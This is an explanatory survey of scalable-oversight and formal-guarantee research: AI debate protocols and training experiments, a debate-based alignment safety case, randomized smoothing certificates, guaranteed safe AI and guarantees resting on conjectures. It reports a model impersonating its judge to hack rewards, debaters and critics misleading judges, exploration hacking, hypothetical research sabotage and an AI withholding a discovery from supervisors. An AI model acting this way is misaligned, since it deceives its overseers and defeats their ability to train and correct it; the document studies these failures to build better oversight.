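Experiments with people revealed the first serious problems. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued before human judges, many of them about physics problems such as the motion of a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. New rules dealt with most of these tricks. For example, the rules for AI debaters address ambiguity by saving a copy of the debater at the time of each statement. The opponent can question that copy, which has no information about the later debate.

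Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. They give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its prime factors is much harder. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

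In this case the honest debater might still persuade the judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find the error proves little. In the physics debates, the honest debater could not make a similar argument. Barnes and Christiano describe a strategy that a dishonest debater can use on many questions. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

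An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one to the judge. Any single step the judge examines is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one. Some honest arguments about the physics questions ran to about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and one false step could ruin them. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side.

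Irving and others had already pointed out that real debaters might be unable to play optimally. Barnes and Christiano then found how easily people could exploit this in ordinary language. They concluded that a debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. Later protocols used both approaches.

### Writing everything out, or estimating where the flaw might be

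*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol in which the whole argument must be written out. If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the problem is. A person helping to train a model to write contracts would see a fixed number of sentences whether the contract filled ten pages or a thousand. The protocol also allows for judges who don't always give the same answer, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem for this case in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

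This solves the problem of obfuscation but places heavy demands on debaters. A debater has to write out its complete reasoning in a form that people could check if they had the time. A coding model would have to explain how and why every part of its program works. This requirement excludes much of what experts know because, as Barnes and Christiano observe, an expert can have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to give an argument that a layperson could follow. The honest debater also has to predict accurately what human judges would say.

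*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to splitting claims into smaller ones but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, now the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, and Alice picks one whose estimate she says is wrong. Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither side knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice repeats the trick one level down, it is off by only about one. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's errors, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

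The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a good response that takes comparable computing effort. This guarantee is limited because Bob's response depends on Alice's strategy, so training has to let Bob adapt to Alice, an arrangement known in game theory as a Stackelberg equilibrium. The result also holds only on average over many questions, rather than for each one. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion stays the same despite small errors about its parts, and she must be able to answer every subquestion that comes up.

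An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, where the chance of one subclaim depends on the answers to others, and this made its main theorem wrong. Three computer scientists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the corrected version, dated July 2026. The correction had nothing to do with changes in AI models. Anyone who had relied on the preprint had the wrong conditions for the guarantee, and experiments with debaters were unlikely to reveal that.

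### How sensitive an argument may be

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun, Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen also proposed a protocol that quantifies stability. In their example, the claim is that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept it if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet that standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of catching a lie.

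If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to create a false majority. Checking one of those 50 papers at random has a 1/50 chance of catching the lie.

The measure behind these figures is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A sensitive block is any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, keeping the total as small as possible while making the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. That total is ρ. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the false subclaims must form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

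In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Before picking a subclaim, Bob checks ρ, and Alice loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Alice has to break down the chosen subclaim in the same way, and after an agreed number of levels, *d*, a person judges the remaining claim. If Alice's answer is false, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*^.

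Suppose the debate goes three levels deep and splits each claim into 99 subclaims. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 human judgements.

| Alice's claim at each level | ρ | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed to catch it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims are true | about 4 | 1 in 4³ = 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims are true | 50 | 1 in 50³ = 125,000 | about 576,000 |

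Each debate needs at most one human judgement. For the robust argument, 293 judgements replace nearly a million. For the fragile argument, debate reduces the number of judgements by less than half. The limit on ρ is meant to exclude such arguments.

This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger because it applies to every individual question and makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning each debater's best policy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training, which is plausible because neither side has to adapt to the other's changing strategy to do well.

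Li and colleagues also prove that this approach can't be improved much. If the best way of breaking down a question has sensitivity ρ at every level, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, seeing only its answers to questions, needs on the order of ρ^*d*^ judgements. A better protocol would have to exploit limits on Alice's computing power or learn something about how people reach their judgements. They consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like computer code.

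The excluded arguments include mathematical proofs. A proof fails if any one of its steps does, so a proof with 99 steps has a ρ of 99 and random checks save nothing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests leaving mathematics to proof checkers such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many imprecise pieces of evidence, as in much of empirical science. Researchers who test debate on language models mostly use mathematics, code and logic puzzles instead, because they need to know the right answers to measure whether debate works.

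### Debates between language models

Early tests of debate gave mixed results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, recount that in 2022, debates between people about long stories didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with language models when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In an experiment led by Zachary Kenton the same year, debate helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

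Newer models have done better even without that advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired a strong model with a weaker judge from the same developer and gave them programming problems or abstract logic puzzles. The strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how many percentage points the critic added to the judge's score, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

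| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a gain, where judges checked the solution much less often after a critic had commented. The three pairings that did gain were also the most capable, which is encouraging for a method meant for later models. But Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general ability.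 They also cite a 2025 comparison by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which debate was the best of four forms of oversight, but all four became less reliable as the supervised system's lead over its supervisor grew.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, each added round lets the judge settle harder questions. These results are good evidence that a second opinion helps a weak judge, but they barely test the part of the theory that would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

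### Training debaters

The theorems are about players who have already learned to play well, so the most relevant experiments train the players. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a mid-sized Gemini 2.5 model on competition mathematics, using a smaller, weaker judge that stayed fixed. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes that accepted it. In debate training, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the reward for a critique was the share of votes that did not accept the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

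Under ordinary training, the model quickly learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, a failure known as reward hacking.

With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy declines after its peak would be hard to use safely.

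They also looked for the cycle of honesty and relapse that had worried the inventors of debate. They made solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training play against each other, to see whether the later ones were better. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling. Levelling off doesn't show that either had reached the best possible play. In a separate experiment, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth. The plateau may therefore reflect what this judge could be persuaded of as much as what the critic could find out.

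The success also depended on settings that don't follow from any theorem. Without a length limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour length. The team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and cut the learning rate to a quarter of its previous value. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless someone restricts the players in this way. The word limit compensates for a particular judge's weakness, so a judge with other weaknesses may need a different limit. Debate therefore has an empirically tuned part, which can become outdated as other tuned methods do.

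At about the same time, Thomas Wells and colleagues trained Qwen models on easier mathematics, with less success. Their models solved more problems, but the critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy and that this led Wells's team to handicap its models. They may be right, but the different outcomes of two similar experiments suggest that the result is sensitive to such choices.

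### A failed test of prover-estimator debate

The Gemini experiment used a single critique, without subclaims or estimated probabilities. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) instead trained models on a version of prover-estimator debate. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small one-billion-parameter model, to debate multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Much larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, decided whether the final subclaims were true. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned from the correct answers to the subclaims in every round. The prover learned only in every fifth round, so at most 20 times.

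Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that the players settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way neural networks learn, not to the small size of the models.

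Their own measurements don't support this explanation very well. A standard measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou remark that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same. The prover hardly responded to the incentives and so did not learn to exploit anything, which means the result can't show that those incentives lead to bad strategies.

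Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, which is the best evidence against the role of scale. But the largest run lasted only 120 rounds, and even eight billion parameters is small for a task that requires breaking down an argument about a long text. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator put nearly everything close to 50%. These are failures of basic competence, and Guan and Hou say they point to a need for more advanced models. They also list model size, shallow debates and noisy verdicts from the larger models as limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

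The experiment does show that an equilibrium can exist in theory while a reasonable attempt at training makes no progress towards it. It is still unknown whether larger models would reach it. Related training has already helped to produce at least one large model, DeepSeekMath-V2, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites. DeepSeek had one model criticise proofs and another criticise the criticism. However, the purpose was to improve mathematical reasoning, and the task is of the fragile kind that the newest theorems do not cover.

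### From a theorem to an argument for safety

The most detailed account of what debate would have to achieve in practice is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a report, and then the data centre resets. Their argument has four steps:

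1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Debate theory mainly supports the second step, and only if the people who judge the final claims don't make systematic mistakes. The first step is the weakest. If rewards levelled off, that would suggest training was complete, but it could also happen because an agent was exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, the agent could hide a good counterargument from people by never trying it. One test would be to freeze one debater and train its opponent further, to see whether the opponent starts winning more often. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how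 to rule out exploration hacking, and that a strong argument of this kind isn't possible at present.

In the third step, the agent's answers and actions still go through debates while it is in use, and the developer regularly retrains it on the results. Debate therefore doesn't rely on good behaviour lasting without further training, whereas a method stored for an emergency might have to. This approach suits research in a sealed data centre, where a few errors do little harm, but it would be no help where a single bad action could be disastrous.

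### What a new model changes

Sorting the assumptions by what could invalidate them shows where debate is likely to last. The table omits the original assumption of unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | Every protocol | None |
| The question has a stable breakdown | The 2025 and 2026 protocols | None on the question, but the model has to find the breakdown |
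| The honest debater can answer the subquestions | All three repaired protocols | Probably easier to meet as models improve |
| People judge the last claim correctly | Every protocol | People stay the same but face more skilful persuasion |
| An AI judge can stand in for people | Most training in practice | Needs new tests whenever the judge or the debaters change |
| Training gets close to the equilibrium | Any use with trained networks | Needs new evidence for each model and training method |

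No line in this table refers to the internal design of a neural network. The 2018 paper stressed that debate puts no restrictions on the structure of the agents. The prover-estimator theorem also measures Bob's computing effort relative to Alice's, so it still applies when both get stronger. This gives debate an advantage over a probe, which has to be refitted to each model's activations.

The most serious weakness is that whether debaters get anywhere near the equilibrium can depend on the training algorithm, and no theorem about the rules of the game can settle that. A more capable model might be better at breaking down arguments but also more likely to hold back during training. Developers at least know from the theory to look for this, but they don't yet have a reliable test for it.

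Debate has aged well as a theory. The 2018 theorem is still true, and the main later discoveries, obfuscated arguments and the error in the preprint, came from closer examination rather than from new kinds of models. It is too early to tell how well debate will age as a working method. The Gemini experiment is the strongest evidence for training with debate, but it involved a mid-sized model, one judge and one kind of task, and did not use any of the protocols that deal with obfuscation.

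Retained effect can't be calculated from a single model generation. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with a later model and judge, first with the same word limit and learning rate, and then measure how much retuning it took to recover any lost effect. It would be equally useful to train capable models on the 2026 protocol, using questions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence, the kind its theorem covers.

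## Formal guarantees and the assumptions they depend on

The original theorem about debate has lasted because it describes a game whose rules don't change when a new model is released. Other guarantees are about a network's weights, a power grid or the difficulty of a mathematical problem. A correct proof never becomes false, but its guarantee is useful only while its assumptions still describe the thing it is about.

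### A theorem that treats the network as a black box

Randomized smoothing, which takes a classifier's most frequent answer over many noisy copies of a picture, shows this well because researchers have applied one theorem to several generations of networks. Let σ be the noise level, p_A the probability that the classifier gives its most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no attacker can change the final answer with an alteration smaller than the certified radius:

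R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker limited to alterations of size 0.64 could change one pixel by about 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by about five levels each.

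The proof uses no information about the inside of the network. Adding random noise turns one picture into a cloud of similar pictures, and an attack moves the whole cloud slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the answers can change. Cohen and colleagues considered every possible classifier that gives answer A on 90% of the first cloud and worked out which would do worst on the second. That classifier divides the space of pictures along a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. A shift of 0.64 reduces its share of A answers from 90% to 50%, and any other classifier that starts at 90% does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier than these probabilities.

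Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from thousands of noisy copies of the input and uses a lower bound, usually with 99.9% confidence. The same theorem can certify a larger radius for a network that gives the same answer on more of those copies. If the network gave answer A on 99% of noisy copies and the runner-up on 1%, the radius in the example would grow from 0.64 to 1.16.

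### What newer networks got out of it

A new network brings this improvement only if it can recognise pictures through heavy noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared ImageNet classifiers trained with and without noisy pictures. Smoothing certified the correct answer at radius 0.5 for 45.4% of pictures with the noise-trained classifiers, but only 0.2% with the others. If a developer swapped in an ordinary network, the theorem would still hold, but it would certify the correct answer for very few pictures at that radius.

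One solution is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Diffusion models are suited to this because they generate images by removing noise step by step. A 2021 attempt with them certified 41% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, less than the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had reached in 2019 by training a classifier on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) suspected that the earlier diffusion models were not good enough. They combined a newer one with a strong classifier, trained neither further, and reached 71.1%. They say their method needed no new technical ideas, and it uses the same certificate as Cohen and colleagues.

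| Smoothed classifier for ImageNet | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | At radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: trained on noisy pictures | 49% | 12% |
| 2021: early diffusion model as denoiser | 41% | Not reported |
| June 2022: newer diffusion model, large ready-made classifier | 71.1% | 13.1% |
| November 2022: the same two networks, with repeated denoising | 77.8% | 25.8% |
| January 2025: one network trained to do both jobs | 64.0% | Not reported |
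| September 2025: smaller classifier trained to handle the denoiser's errors | 74% | 29% |

The highest figure at radius 0.5 appears to be the 77.8% from *DensePure* (2022), which denoises every noisy copy 40 times and takes a majority vote. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) timed a version with only five votes at 52 minutes per picture, a rate at which 40 votes would take about seven hours. The single network from January 2025 needs less than two minutes. The 74% in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* comes from 100 pictures, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Certified accuracy at this radius therefore rose quickly until 2022 and has shown no clear rise since.

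Much of the earlier rise came from the classifier. *Robust Representation Consistency Model* repeated the method of Carlini and colleagues with a smaller classifier that identified 81% of ordinary pictures correctly instead of 89%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 61.0%, about ten points lower than with the large classifier. The large classifier was also trained on pictures outside the standard training set, which most older methods did not use.

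At radius 3.0, better networks barely helped at first, raising the figure from 12% to 13.1% between 2019 and June 2022. Even so, this is a good record for a method more than seven years old, since most earlier heuristic defences soon failed against stronger attacks. The theorem also applies to a kind of model that barely existed in 2019. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied smoothing to LLaVa 1.6 and Llama 3.2, which answer questions about images, and tested it with harmful prompts. Its estimates of how much certified radius is lost with fewer noisy copies held for both models.

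### Cheaper certificates with more assumptions

Smoothing takes a lot of compute because a certificate can require up to 100,000 runs of the network. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the compute, but some of them reintroduce the kind of assumption that the original theorem avoided.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a quick check, adjusted on a sample of pictures. In the paper's main ImageNet test, full smoothing certified 70% of pictures at radius 0.14 and needed 2,000 runs per picture. The quick check certified 56% and needed 51 runs per picture, 50 to choose the answer and one to certify it. The new guarantee is an average over many future pictures. At most 5% of the time, the check will wrongly approve an answer that an attacker has changed.

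This guarantee holds only if the sample is representative of the pictures people will send later, before any attacker alters them. If a hospital adjusts the check using scans from one machine and then buys another, the guarantee can fail even though the network hasn't changed. The original certificate doesn't depend on this assumption because it applies to the particular picture the network is given.

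Lin and colleagues save time in another way, by approximating how noise would spread through the network, treating most of the network as linear for small changes. This reduces the time per ImageNet picture from about two minutes to 11 seconds, and they also report higher certified accuracy. But their proof that the approximation is close applies when the resulting variation in the network's output is small, and smoothing deliberately uses large noise.

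Their own results give a reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, ordinary smoothing without noise training certified 8.4% of images at radius zero, while the approximation certified 85.4%. A certificate at radius zero only requires the smoothed classifier to give the right answer with enough confidence. If it really does so for 8.4% of images, a method that reports 85.4% is probably certifying a different classifier, to which the 2019 theorem does not apply.

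### Harms outside the certificate

A smoothing certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that produces the same answer for every picture with a probability of 0.75. All its answers earn certificates, though nearly all are wrong. An attacker can also alter a picture before it reaches the classifier, which may then certify the wrong answer. The certificate shows how far the altered picture is from the nearest one with a different answer, which may be the original.

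Rotating or shifting a picture can change nearly every pixel, so the total change usually far exceeds any certified radius, even though a person would hardly notice it. The guarantee also does not cover backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions.

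These gaps matter more for alignment than for image recognition. If an AI agent sabotages a project after an ordinary request, nobody has altered its input, so there is no distance to measure. The smoothing theorem has lasted partly because it is about something simple, the distance between two pictures, which means the same thing for every generation of models. But that distance was only ever a rough substitute for what people wanted to prevent.

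### Proofs about one set of weights

Network verification instead works through the actual weights. One common technique, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for every input and calculates the range of each later value, layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network computes 2*x* − *y* and answers "cat" whenever the result is positive. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. It is always positive, so changing the inputs within these ranges cannot change the answer.

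Now suppose that further training changes the calculation to 1.5*x* − 2.5*y*. The result lies between 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 and 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, so it can be negative and the guarantee no longer holds. The old proof is still correct, but it applies to a network that is no longer in use. Developers change weights often, so such a proof may be useful only until the next round of fine-tuning.

Smoothing certificates also depend on the current network, since retraining changes p_A and p_B, but a developer can get new ones by running the same software on the new network. Verification software may also work unchanged if only the weights have changed, but a new type of layer can require mathematical research to derive new bounds. According to Cullen and colleagues, exact verification also requires big changes to training and limits the choice of architecture, and until recently it could handle few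 types of network.

Verification has been hard to scale too. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal activations. Approximate methods scale further but still have much lower certified accuracy than smoothing on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues list a verified network from 2023 with a certified accuracy of 35% at radius 0.14, against 56% for smoothing on a somewhat different network. The verified network does have the practical advantage of certifying an image in a single run.

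### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about pictures or weights cannot cover what an AI system does to the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods for this and called it guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
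- The verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish a probability instead of a certainty.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system controls large batteries on an electricity grid. The world model describes how supply and demand change the grid's frequency, and the specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz. The AI proposes a plan for the next hour, with a proof that the chance of the frequency leaving this range is below one in a million. The verifier checks the proof before the plan goes ahead.

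If the operator replaces the AI with a newer one, the newer system's plans go through the same check. The proof is about the plan and the grid, so it doesn't depend on how the AI works. The verifier should last because it only has to check logical steps, which is much easier than finding them.

The world model is more likely to become outdated. Five years later, thousands of homes may have solar panels and car chargers that the equations leave out. The AI would still produce valid proofs about the old grid, and the verifier would accept them. The failure would go unnoticed unless somebody compared the predictions with the grid's actual behavior. The specification can also become outdated, for example when new factory equipment needs a steadier frequency. A more capable AI could make both problems worse, because it searches more plans and is more likely to find one that passes only due to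 an error in the world model.

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model for the most dangerous cases. A power grid follows known physics, but a model that covered an AI system's attempts to persuade people or design proteins would need a reliable theory of human psychology or cell biology. Supporters reply that the world model can contain ranges instead of exact numbers, as long as the proof holds for every value in each range. An independent monitor can also watch for departures from the model and hand control to a simple backup system.

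These replies are convincing for a grid, where sensors report every second and engineers know what a safe fallback looks like, but less so when harm happens quickly or is hard to measure. Widening the ranges also leaves fewer useful plans that can be proven safe in every case the ranges allow.

Critics also doubt the specifications, since nobody knows how to define "harm" mathematically. Supporters answer that many valuable applications need only narrow requirements, such as staying within a frequency range, and that AI systems can help people write and check longer ones. This is a reasonable case for using the method in engineering, but it doesn't show that the method could make a general-purpose assistant safe.

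### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has been trying to put this approach into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, first led by Dalrymple, published its original thesis in early 2024. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised version, describes the aim as showing that frontier AI could be economically useful in business and in safety-critical work. The programme's plans included building mathematical tools for this purpose and developing specialised AI systems that could use them.

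ARIA gave up the second part in late 2025. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. The agency decided it would achieve more by making the tools broader and more powerful, so that the next generation of AI could build on them.

As of 2026, Nora Ammann directs the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the core mission is still to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI. The programme is moving towards practical uses, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and plans to release its tools as open infrastructure. ARIA accepts *Safeguarded AI* funding applications at any time and reviews them every quarter, but expects to support only a few projects this way.

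In less than two years, the part of the programme tied to a particular stage of AI development became outdated, while the mathematical part did not. The choice of software and chips as first applications fits this pattern, because people design both from exact written descriptions. Much of the world model therefore already exists and changes only when somebody changes the design. That will make it harder to learn from these projects how the approach would cope with a world model that drifts.

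### Guarantees that hold in the limit

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a system will be acceptably safe given enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Q-learning, a classic example of these algorithms, in its simplest form keeps a table that estimates the long-term reward for every combination of situation and action. After each action, it slightly corrects the relevant entry. Every entry converges to its true value if there are finitely many combinations, the program keeps trying all of them, and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. The proof relies on being able to correct each entry without changing the others.

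A language model can't be trained on every possible text, so it has to generalise from the texts in its training data. The same weights process many inputs, so correcting one answer can change thousands of others. As a result, training may converge on a poor solution or fail to converge at all. Even a model that does well on all its training data may behave badly on new inputs, because there are usually many ways to fit the data and only some of them generalise well. Nobody has proved that the usual training methods avoid the bad solutions for networks like those in use.

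Resolution's researchers plan to assume certain things about training, rather than prove them, and then prove that a protocol is safe if those assumptions hold. For debate, they might assume that training gets close to the best possible play. The guarantee would last as long as new training methods kept meeting the assumptions, which somebody would have to check for each generation.

The number of training examples that counts as "large enough" can also change without affecting the theorem. In an invented example, suppose a proof limits the rate of unsafe answers to *C*/√*n* after *n* training examples, where *C* depends on the model. If *C* is 10, a limit of one unsafe answer in 10,000 requires ten billion examples. If *C* is 100 for the next model, the same limit requires a trillion. The guarantee covers both models, but the developer may be able to collect enough examples only for the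 first. Developers can't predict this from an asymptotic theorem that doesn't give the value of *C*.

### Guarantees that rest on a conjecture

Some theorems depend on statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. Until October 2026, one of the most widely used was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n*^ steps. According to the hypothesis, better methods could reduce this only to 2^δ*n*^ for some fixed δ above zero, so the time would still grow exponentially.

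An AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in work the company released on 26 October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the work included a computer-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. A stronger version of the hypothesis is also false, because it implies the original.

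Many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". They are all still valid, because an implication with a false premise is true, but they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions. In 2015, for example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that a much faster way to compute the edit distance between two texts, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, would refute the stronger hypothesis. This was good evidence that no such method existed, but it no longer is. There may still be none, since a faster method for 3-SAT doesn't provide one for edit distance.

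The debate theorem of 2018 did not assume the hypothesis, so it is unaffected. If other safety guarantees had assumed it, users could at least have found out within days which ones to stop relying on, because authors state such assumptions in their theorems. Few tuned methods come with a list of their assumptions.

A conjecture can look as solid as ever until somebody refutes it, whereas a tuned monitor may lose accuracy gradually. This is a particular problem when the guarantee is meant to restrain an AI system that is good at mathematics. The system might find a faster algorithm that refutes the conjecture before its supervisors do, and it would not have to disclose it. Decades of failed human attempts are good evidence that people will not refute a conjecture soon, but weaker evidence that the next model will not.

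### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers have depended on unproved conjectures for half a century, and some debate researchers take cryptography as a model. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses the hope that debate protocols for AI training will resemble the cryptographic protocols used in secure computer systems, having proofs under clear assumptions and also matching how real systems behave.

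A typical security proof in cryptography shows that anyone who could break a protocol could also solve a well-studied problem, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. The designers don't have to foresee every attack as long as that problem stays hard. When methods for solving it improve, users choose longer keys. If it becomes easy, they switch to a protocol based on another problem. Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not by itself break encryption, because a method can beat exponential time and still be far too slow to use. Factoring methods have beaten exponential time for decades, but longer keys have kept them too slow to break encryption.

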